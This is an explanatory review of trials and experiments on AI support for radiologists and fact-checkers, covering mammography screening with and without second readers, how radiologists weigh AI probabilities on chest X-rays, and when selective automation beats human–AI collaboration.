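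Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women who have them get unnecessary surgery or other treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never have done so. Another 33 were invasive cancers of grade I, the least aggressive. But Hernström and colleagues point out that no more low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts were found in the AI group than in the control group, and that 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, were found in the AI group, compared with 6 in the control group. The two groups had similar numbers of cancers at stage 2 or beyond (73 and 76).

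### Waiting for the missed cancers

The investigators' main question was about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. They provide a delayed count of the cancers that normal results had left undetected.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists miss. Some interval cancers are new, fast-growing tumours that no radiologist could have seen at screening. According to Lång and colleagues, retrospective studies found highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in only 20–30% of cases. Some missed cancers also cause no symptoms before the next screening round, so they are never counted. Randomisation helps with the new tumours because they should be about equally common in both groups. Any difference beyond chance then comes from how radiologists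 read the mammograms.

Without this follow-up, the trial could have looked like a success even if the new method was dangerous. Suppose the marks had helped radiologists find 40 extra slow-growing cancers, but the loss of the second reader had made them miss 20 aggressive ones. Screening would have found 20 more cancers overall, and the harm would have appeared only as the 20 women developed symptoms. Older detection software gave some reason to worry. In a study cited by Lång and colleagues, detected in situ cancers rose by 34% after the software was introduced, though this could have been chance, and there was no parallel rise in invasive cancers.

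MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The investigators set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing interval cancers against the reduction in reading. At the control group's rate, 20% would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, a real harm to accept in exchange for nearly halving the work.

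The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20, the investigators could rule out an increase as large as their margin of 20%. They could not have ruled out an increase of 15%. The trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better, because the confidence interval includes 1. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

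Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls this reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These counts overlap, since one tumour can be in all three categories, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as description.

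The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group's total is 65 higher. Part of that difference may be chance, and the rest must be cancers that, without AI, doctors would not have diagnosed before the next screening round. If radiologists find correspondingly fewer cancers in the AI group at later rounds, they caught those cancers early. Otherwise, some of the women probably had unnecessary treatment.

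### A package that cannot be taken apart

The investigators compared two complete procedures, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. Removing a reader is unlikely to have helped radiologists find cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores and the marks. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, supports this. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection in that study was 13.8% higher with AI support, although a single radiologist read every mammogram and there was no sorting between one reader and two.

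If the marks account for most of the benefit, a screening programme with enough radiologists might find even more cancers by adding the marks and keeping both readers. Researchers would need a trial with more groups to test this, for example one with double reading and marks, and one with sorting but no marks.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the software had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. A stable false-positive rate can only rule out commission errors, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a misplaced mark. Overlooking a tumour because the score was low is an omission error, which would not raise that rate. Interval cancer results are a better check on omission errors, and they are reassuring on average. Lång and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on the software too much over time if trials show that it is safe.

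A woman with a normal result can still have an interval cancer, and the score only roughly predicts which women will. About one woman in 650 in the AI group later had one, compared with one in 570 in the control group. In retrospective studies with the same version of the software, 45% of interval cancers came from examinations with a score of 10. The rest, more than half, came from examinations that would have gone to a single reader in MASAI.

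The results may also not apply elsewhere, because all the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone.

### German radiologists who chose when to use it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger German study of a different kind of help, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Every mammogram still had two readers, one or both of whom could use software from the Berlin company Vara. The software labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. If the radiologist read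 the images and judged them normal, an alert then showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

The software recorded each step of the safety net, which is useful for research. It showed radiologists an alert in 2,233 examinations. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, although the second reader might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the alert in the other 1,156 examinations, and only follow-up can show how often they were right.

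After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The adjustment matters because women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their old program for the rest, so the AI group had more than its share of easy cases. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%.

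Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether they had the tag. They also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, and the effect disappeared, as it should have. This makes the result more credible, but it can't rule out that radiologists chose between the programs for reasons not recorded in the data. MASAI is better evidence that AI support caused an increase in detection. PRAIM makes a similar increase plausible with other software, five makes of machine and many more radiologists.

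In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations the software had tagged "normal", or one in about 7,700. The software also computed tags for the control group, where radiologists working without AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 "normal" examinations, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, as those using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those without a tag or an alert. But radiologists recalled women with tagged examinations about as often in both groups (1.2% with AI and 1.1% without), and with so few cancers, the difference in detection could come from chance or from how radiologists chose their cases. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer data yet, so nobody knew how many cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed.

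### Should anyone read the normal ones?

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with a score of 1. Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
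| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Examinations with scores of 1 to 7 made up about two thirds of the remaining reading, and radiologists found six of the 244 cancers in them. This is the best argument for selective automation in screening. Another comes from PRAIM, where radiologists using AI recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged "normal" to find those 20 cancers. Nearly all of these women got a frightening letter and further tests that found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared every tagged examination, radiologists would have had 57% less to read and would have recalled 15% fewer women than the control group, while finding 16.7% more cancers.

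Some hospital and company leaders want to act on such figures. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of New York's public hospital system told a conference in April 2026 that AI could replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. In September, Vara obtained its European certification for clearing screening examinations without a radiologist. Under this arrangement, at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal (Vara, 2026). National guidelines will determine whether any screening programme adopts it.

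Critics mainly object that the evidence for letting AI clear mammograms alone comes from a different arrangement. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites in support of the certification, tested double reading with AI, not clearance by AI alone. Lång and colleagues argue that radiologists should keep the final decision, partly because the legal position of AI as a sole reader is uncertain. Software that reads only the images also can't take account of symptoms that women report, such as a lump. In MASAI, such symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, so a programme would need another way to pick them up.

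The most direct evidence comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which compared standard double reading with a procedure in which software cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the workload fell by more than 60% and cancer detection rose by over 15%, but recalls also rose by around 14%. Software can't find a cancer by clearing an examination, so the extra detection must have come from the AI support on the remaining ones. The trial was still under way in March 2026, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

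The figures from MASAI and PRAIM suggest that clearance would probably miss few of the cancers that radiologists now find. They are much weaker evidence about the cancers that radiologists overlook, or about what would happen if the software got worse after an update or a change of machine. To guard against such a decline, Vara has a monitoring system that tracks hardware changes and daily performance, and returns a site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits. According to The Next Web, the system also tracks cancer detection and recall rates.

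Such monitoring should catch a sudden failure, but a small, steady loss would be hard to see. If the software had cleared all the tagged examinations in PRAIM's AI group, the detection rate would have fallen from 6.44 to 6.36 per 1,000, which no single site could distinguish from ordinary variation. Random audits would not help much either, because at PRAIM's rate of one cancer in 7,700, radiologists who reread 10,000 cleared mammograms would expect to find one or two. A programme that adopts clearance will therefore have to rely on interval cancers to estimate how many tumours the software has missed, and wait about two years for the data.

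## Radiologists given AI probabilities for chest X-rays

The MASAI investigators changed several things at once, so they could not tell how a visible AI score affects a radiologist's judgement. Agarwal and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment on chest X-rays. They had 227 professional radiologists read old cases and varied only the information that came with each image.

### Four versions of the same case

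Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the AI's probabilities from that of the history and shows whether either helps more when the other is present.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions. The radiologists also gave a probability for each condition, using a slider from 0 to 100%, which recorded doubt that a yes-or-no answer would have hidden. They then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

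Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient's X-ray only once. To learn how advice changes a radiologist's opinion, researchers need that radiologist to read the same image with and without it. So 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The gap seems to have been long enough, because AI predictions from an earlier session did not shift their later answers towards the AI's. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

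Before they started, the radiologists learned how well the AI had performed compared with other radiologists and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They seem to have taken the task seriously, since they agreed with the diagnostic standard about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the cases.

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital set that standard. Each read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%.

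### An accurate adviser that did not help on average

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking images by how likely they were to show a condition. Given one image with a condition and one without, it gave the higher probability to the image with the condition 85% of the time. The best formula for combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's would have raised this to 88% and beaten 86% of the radiologists.

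The radiologists did not achieve this gain. The table gives the average effects, where distance is the gap between two probabilities. If the panel judges that a condition is present and a radiologist gives it a 70% probability, her distance from the panel is 0.30.

| | X-ray only | Change when AI is added | Change when history is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
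| Distance from the panel | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Seconds per case | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists clearly paid attention to the AI, because their answers moved almost a fifth of the way towards it. But they got no closer to the panel, since the change of +0.003 (standard error 0.004) is indistinguishable from zero. Clinical history brought them about 4% closer, a small but statistically significant improvement. Neither the AI nor the clinical history saved time.

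The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, the assessments of radiologists who saw the prediction moved closer to the panel's. When the probability was in the middle of the range, their assessments moved further away and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

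The harm from middling predictions is surprising, because a probability such as 40% shows radiologists that the AI is uncertain. Someone who reasoned perfectly could never do worse on average with this extra information, because she could ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have made a mistake when they combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

### How much weight each opinion gets

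To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared how radiologists revised their judgments with how they should have revised them. The comparison is easiest in odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the researchers then allowed each opinion to have its own weight:

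log(odds after seeing the AI) = *d* × log(odds from her own reading) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*.

The likelihood ratio can also be calculated in two ways, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. A perfect reasoner considers how informative the AI's prediction is for images that already look like this one to her. A radiologist who ignores the overlap considers how informative it is for X-rays in general, as though the AI had examined separate evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call this error "signal dependence neglect".

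The researchers estimated all this using data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. They used machine learning to estimate how likely the panel was to find a condition, given a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. Then they checked which version of the equation best matched what the radiologists reported after seeing the AI's probabilities.

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better (3.25, where lower is better) than two versions in which they allow for it (29.27 and 32.22). In the best-fitting version, *d* was 0.88, close to full weight, but *b* was only 0.26. With these weights, the radiologist in the earlier example would move from 20% to only about 30%, instead of the 50% that would be correct if the software's flag was independent evidence.

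### Counting the same shadow twice

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but that alone would not explain why AI help did harm. An invented example shows the difference.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. She considers a missed condition twice as bad as a false alarm, roughly as the median radiologist in the experiment did, so she should recommend follow-up if the probability is above 33%. She doesn't recommend it here because 31% is below that threshold.

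Now the AI flags the image, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. If the flag reflects something she could not see, she should multiply her odds by four again, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and her own reading full weight, she reaches only 39%. That estimate is too low, but it is above 33%, so she makes the right recommendation.

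But suppose the AI flagged the image only because of the shadow. She has already taken the shadow into account, so the flag adds no information and she should stay at 31%. If she treats the flag as new evidence, she again moves to 39% and recommends follow-up. This time she is wrong, and she would have made the right recommendation without the AI.

A radiologist whose only fault is automation neglect always adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but by too little. If the AI changes her recommendation, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's too, because a perfect reasoner would adjust further in the same direction. If it doesn't, she is no worse off than before. So on average the AI can only help her. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a radiologist who gives full weight to her own reading. There can be exceptions with any other weight, but they estimate the weight at 0.88 and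 consider that close enough to 1 for the proof to be a good guide.

Ignoring the overlap removes this protection, because it can make the radiologist adjust her estimate too far or even in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and that she sees a suspicious patch on an image. Of every 100 images with a patch like this, 60 show the condition. The AI gives 50 of those 100 images a high score, and 40 of them show the condition. It gives the other 50 a score of 30%, and 20 of them show it. If the AI gives her image 30%, she should therefore lower her estimate from 60% to 40%, because 30% is a low score for an image with such a patch. If she ignored the overlap, she would raise her estimate instead, because 30% is higher than the 15% rate among all patients.

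A radiologist who ignores the overlap instead compares the AI's score of 30% with the usual risk of 15%. Because the score is twice the usual risk, she takes it as a sign of disease. Even with a weight of only 0.26 on the AI, she raises her estimate from 60% to about 65%.

The radiologists in the experiment did much the same. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although perfect reasoners would have reported lower ones.

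Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the expected effect of ignoring the overlap. In about 25% of readings, radiologists were expected to move in the right direction and not too far, and the AI brought them 0.095 closer to the panel. In 52%, they were expected to move in the right direction but possibly too far, and the AI took them 0.032 further away. In the remaining 23%, they were expected to move in the wrong direction, and the AI took them 0.042 further away. Weighted by their shares, these effects average about 0.002 further from the panel, close to the overall average of 0.003 further away.

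The equation predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It implies a gain of 0.018, but the actual gain was 0.095, so it probably leaves out something else that radiologists do.

The evidence for automation neglect is also weaker than the evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap. Some radiologists state probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. When the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities for this, the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own reading. On those figures, radiologists barely favour their own reading over the AI. In a later fact-checking experiment, researchers attributed people's weak response to AI to a different cause.

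### When an AI's opinion is worth showing

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out more generally when this kind of double counting makes AI help harmful. They define the value of some information as the reduction in expected loss that a perfect reasoner could get from it. The AI's value to a radiologist is then what the two know together minus what she knows alone:

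v(AI, given the human) = v(AI and human together) − v(human)

An excellent AI can have almost no value in this sense if it only detects what the doctor has already seen. With a very rare disease, though, an AI can be valuable even if neither its evidence nor the doctor's is strong enough to justify treatment alone, because the two together may be.

The actual benefit to people is this value minus a penalty for combining the two opinions badly, so AI help does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. Amin and colleagues show that when people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, the outcome depends on how good the AI is and how much of its information they already have.

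- With little overlap, showing the AI helps even people who use it imperfectly. Once the AI is good enough, it does better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse and the hospital should hide it. A better one helps them, and a still better one should decide alone.
- With high overlap, showing the AI is never the best choice. The hospital should rely on the human until the AI is better, and then on the AI.

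They also show that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it uses the same sources. A more accurate X-ray classifier would therefore still share most of its evidence with the radiologist. A system that searched old records she had not read would share much less, which is an argument for using AI to gather evidence rather than to give a second opinion on the same image.

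Amin and colleagues conclude that, if people never learn to use AI better, improving the AI eventually makes automation the better choice in all three situations. These are mathematical results about an idealised decision-maker, and a hospital can't use them to work out how much overlap there is in its own cases.

### The radiologist or the AI, but rarely both

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital used the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost about $10 and the AI's cost nothing, then looked for the cheapest arrangement at different costs of a missed diagnosis.

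For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but never more than about 51%. Most of those go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The arrangement with the fewest costly mistakes also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist.

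Hardly any cases are best handled by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Where the AI is unsure, showing its prediction makes radiologists worse, so they should read alone. Where it is confident that the condition is absent, showing its prediction makes them better, but the AI alone is better still and costs nothing. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI once missed diagnoses became expensive. The recommendation to rarely combine the two would therefore no longer hold if radiologists learned to reason better.

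This is experimental evidence for the division of labour that Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, has proposed with Eric Topol. However, the calculation deals with one condition at a time, while a radiologist reports on everything in the image. If the AI handles opacity but a radiologist must still check the heart, she has to open the X-ray anyway and saves little time. The hospital gets the full time saving only if the AI can handle every condition that matters for that patient. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain, which the experiment did not test.

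### A different panel, a different answer

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on who defines the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison using the other radiologists in the experiment, instead of the five specialists, to set the standard. The AI then beat only 43% of radiologists if those setting the standard had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had not. With the specialists as the standard, but without the cases where their average was too close to 50% to call, the AI beat 61%.

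A standard based on ordinary radiologists isn't obviously worse, since it averages about 16 opinions per case, compared with five for the specialist panel. It may favour radiologists because they share habits, while the panel may favour the AI for an unidentified reason. Without a definitive test for the conditions being diagnosed, we can't tell which ranking is closer to the truth.

The average effect of AI help also depends on the standard used as the right answer. AI help moved radiologists' estimates 0.006 closer to the specialists' average probability when that average was not rounded to yes or no. It moved them 0.019 further from the standard set by colleagues who saw only the X-ray. Mid-range AI predictions did harm under most of the standards, so that harm is better established than the average effect of zero.

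The benefit of clinical history may be smaller than the headline figure. The five specialists had also read the history, so a radiologist who read it was likely to come closer to their verdicts. The benefit disappears when the standard comes from colleagues who saw only the X-ray (+0.003, standard error 0.004). Reading the history presumably improved the specialists' verdicts, but the experiment can't show how much of the radiologists' improvement was better diagnosis and how much was agreement with people who had read the same notes.

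The measured benefit also depends on how accuracy is scored. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, counting each answer as right or wrong and including all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, or about five fewer mistakes in every 1,000 judgements. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement across a similar range of findings when they measured how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the panel's assessment. The two measures can differ because a radiologist who lowers her probability from 55% to 45% for a condition that is absent goes from wrong to right, even though the probability has changed little. A hospital that cares about the final recommendation may therefore see a small benefit that the distance measure does not capture.

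### Who gains from the AI

About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment gave assessments closer to the panel's when they had the AI. In an earlier analysis of the data, Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve.

Martin added a second trait, calibration, which he measured by comparing each radiologist's average confidence with her accuracy. If she is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time, the gap is five percentage points. He measured these traits on a radiologist's other patients so that one bad reading wouldn't count both as low ability and as room for improvement.

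In an analysis of both traits together, less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and so did better-calibrated ones, whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93), which is about as large as the average gain from the AI itself. This may be because radiologists who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to take advice.

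The result is only suggestive. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and calibration predicts radiologists' gains from the AI only when the analysis also accounts for accuracy. The association is no longer statistically significant with a more detailed measure of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes in ten bands. The analysis is also correlational, so it doesn't show that training a radiologist to be better calibrated would help her use the AI.

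### An old classifier and little practice

CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the image. A newer classifier would probably outperform more than 78% of radiologists. That would strengthen the case for letting the AI decide alone when it is confident, but it would not stop radiologists from double-counting evidence already reflected in the AI's probability. A system that also used the clinical history would change more, because that history is one of the main reasons to involve a human. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. A system that accurately showed which features had influenced its output might help radiologists notice when they are counting the same evidence twice.

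The radiologists also had little chance to learn. They saw 50 examples beforehand but got no feedback on their own cases. The group in Vietnam used the AI in four sessions over at least six weeks, and it helped them no more in the last session than in the first. So exposure alone does not seem to make the AI more helpful, though months of use with feedback might.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* describes an attempt to provide that feedback. Clinicians diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's prediction. With the AI's help they were more accurate than on their own but less accurate than the AI alone, because they didn't follow its predictions often enough. Later, the same clinicians saw their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. They then diagnosed more cases, this time seeing the AI's prediction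 from the start.

The clinicians now followed the AI somewhat more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The experiment changed both the feedback and when clinicians saw the prediction, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The feedback also consisted of averages, so clinicians could not use it to identify the scans on which to trust the AI.

### Faster and better calibrated on brain tumours

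*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI help made radiologists more accurate, faster and better at judging their own certainty. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before an MRI scan because it makes parts of some tumours light up, but the injection is unsuitable for some patients, such as those with kidney disease. Eleven London consultants had the difficult task of predicting from scans without contrast whether any tumour would light up with it. Each read 100 cases with and without the AI.

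This experiment had a better reference standard than the chest X-ray one. All the patients had received a scan with contrast, which neither the radiologists nor the AI saw, so the researchers could check predictions against that scan rather than the average opinion of a panel.

The radiologists' accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% with the AI, and eight of the eleven improved. Their average time per case fell from 46 seconds to 31. They were still less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 82.4%.

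Their confidence also became more informative. The radiologists rated it from 1 to 10, and ideally accuracy would rise by ten percentage points with each extra point of confidence. It rose by 5.1 percentage points without the AI and 10.5 with it. With the AI, their confidence increased from 7.09 to 7.61 for correct answers and decreased from 6.39 to 6.12 for wrong ones. Anyone relying on these reports who could see the ratings would have had a better idea of which reports to doubt.

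The AI may have helped here and not with chest X-rays because it was much further ahead of the radiologists, so its advice may have been valuable enough to outweigh any double counting. But only eleven radiologists took part, and the researchers chose a mix of cases in which half contained a tumour that lit up. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Ruffle and colleagues also let the AI decide, with the radiologist's prediction and confidence as extra information. A computer can learn from past cases how the two opinions relate and allow for their overlap, which radiologists seem to find hard. Accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 84.1%, which could be due to chance with so few radiologists.

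The effect on the AI's confidence was much larger. Working alone, the AI gave every wrong answer the maximum confidence of 10, so a hospital that sent radiologists only the AI's low-confidence cases would have caught none of its mistakes. With the radiologists' input, the AI's average confidence was 6.7 when it was wrong and 8.4 when it was right.

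## Automating the confident cases in fact-checking

The chest X-ray researchers calculated how a hospital could best divide cases between radiologists and the AI, but they did not test that division. Two of them have since tested such a division in fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which statements the AI should decide alone, then measured how well that arrangement performed. The August 2026 version adds a projection for a much newer AI model.

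The 3,501 participants were lay people from the online platform Prolific, so the experiment tests the design of selective automation but provides little evidence about how experts would perform under it.

Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could look up anything they liked before entering the probability that a statement was true, and a probability above 50% counted as answering "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize. They saw the correct answer after each statement.

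The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated it by sorting its raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group. They told participants in the instructions that the AI was calibrated.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They got 73.5% right and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements.

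### Who should decide at each probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky use a single function, V(x), to summarise how people perform with the AI. It gives the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x.

The alternative is to let the AI decide. If x is 0.80, the AI classifies the statement as true and is right 80% of the time. If x is 0.20, it classifies the statement as false and is also right 80% of the time. The accuracy of automation is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, written max{x, 1 − x}.

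Overall accuracy is the average over all statements, so the best policy is to use the more accurate decision-maker at each value of x. This means automating a case if V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x} and otherwise giving it to a person.

A perfect reasoner would never have a case automated under this rule, because she could always match the AI's accuracy by copying its answer, and anything she found out herself could only help. So automation improves accuracy only where people would have done better to copy the AI.

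| AI's probability (x) | Person's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy of automation | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | AI |

People were more accurate when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI was more accurate everywhere else.

V(x) can also help a designer decide how precisely to report the AI's probability. Suppose she shows people 57% for every statement in a mixture whose probabilities are really 24% and 81%. By the estimates in the table, people would get 64% right. If she showed the exact probabilities, they would get about 76% right, the average of 73% and 79% weighted by the mixture. The estimated curve bends upwards across its range, so people should see the exact figure.

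In these calculations, the researchers predicted the results of untried policies by assuming that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption typically fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it would if both looked at the same X-ray. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment, where people's unaided judgements correlated with the AI's at only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

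### Five policies on trial

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Cases the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, AI shown | Below 0.33 or above 0.69 | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, AI hidden | Below 0.40 or above 0.67 | Only that 57% are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
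| People decide, AI shown | None | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, three-level signal | None | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, AI hidden | None | Only that 65% are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. The results for the two policies with automation were only partly measured, because participants never saw the automated statements. The researchers calculated accuracy on those statements from the AI's calibrated probabilities.

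When people decided every statement with the AI's help, they did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than the AI alone (no synergy), which would have got 73.3% right. Selective automation was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who had the AI's help on every statement.

Showing people the AI's probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points when they judged every statement themselves. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The remaining probabilities were all between 0.33 and 0.69 and gave people little guidance, because the AI had already decided the statements where its advice was most useful.

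More elaborate ways of combining human and AI judgments would not have helped much either. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that a formula that optimally combines each person's answer with the AI's probability would be 75.3% accurate, hardly better than selective automation.

The policy also reduced the average time people spent per statement, from about 45 seconds when they decided everything with the AI's help to 20 seconds under selective automation with the AI shown, counting automated statements as zero. An hour of human time therefore covered about 180 statements instead of 80, and accuracy rose as well.

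### Less effort and too much self-confidence

People worked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. They were also less likely to search for evidence.

Seeing the AI's probability did only modest harm. The researchers estimated how often people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer, and seeing the probability barely changed this rate on average. For statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, the rate fell by 2.7 points (standard error 1.3). The harm can be greater in other settings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua with recruiters, in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40% and lowered overall accuracy.

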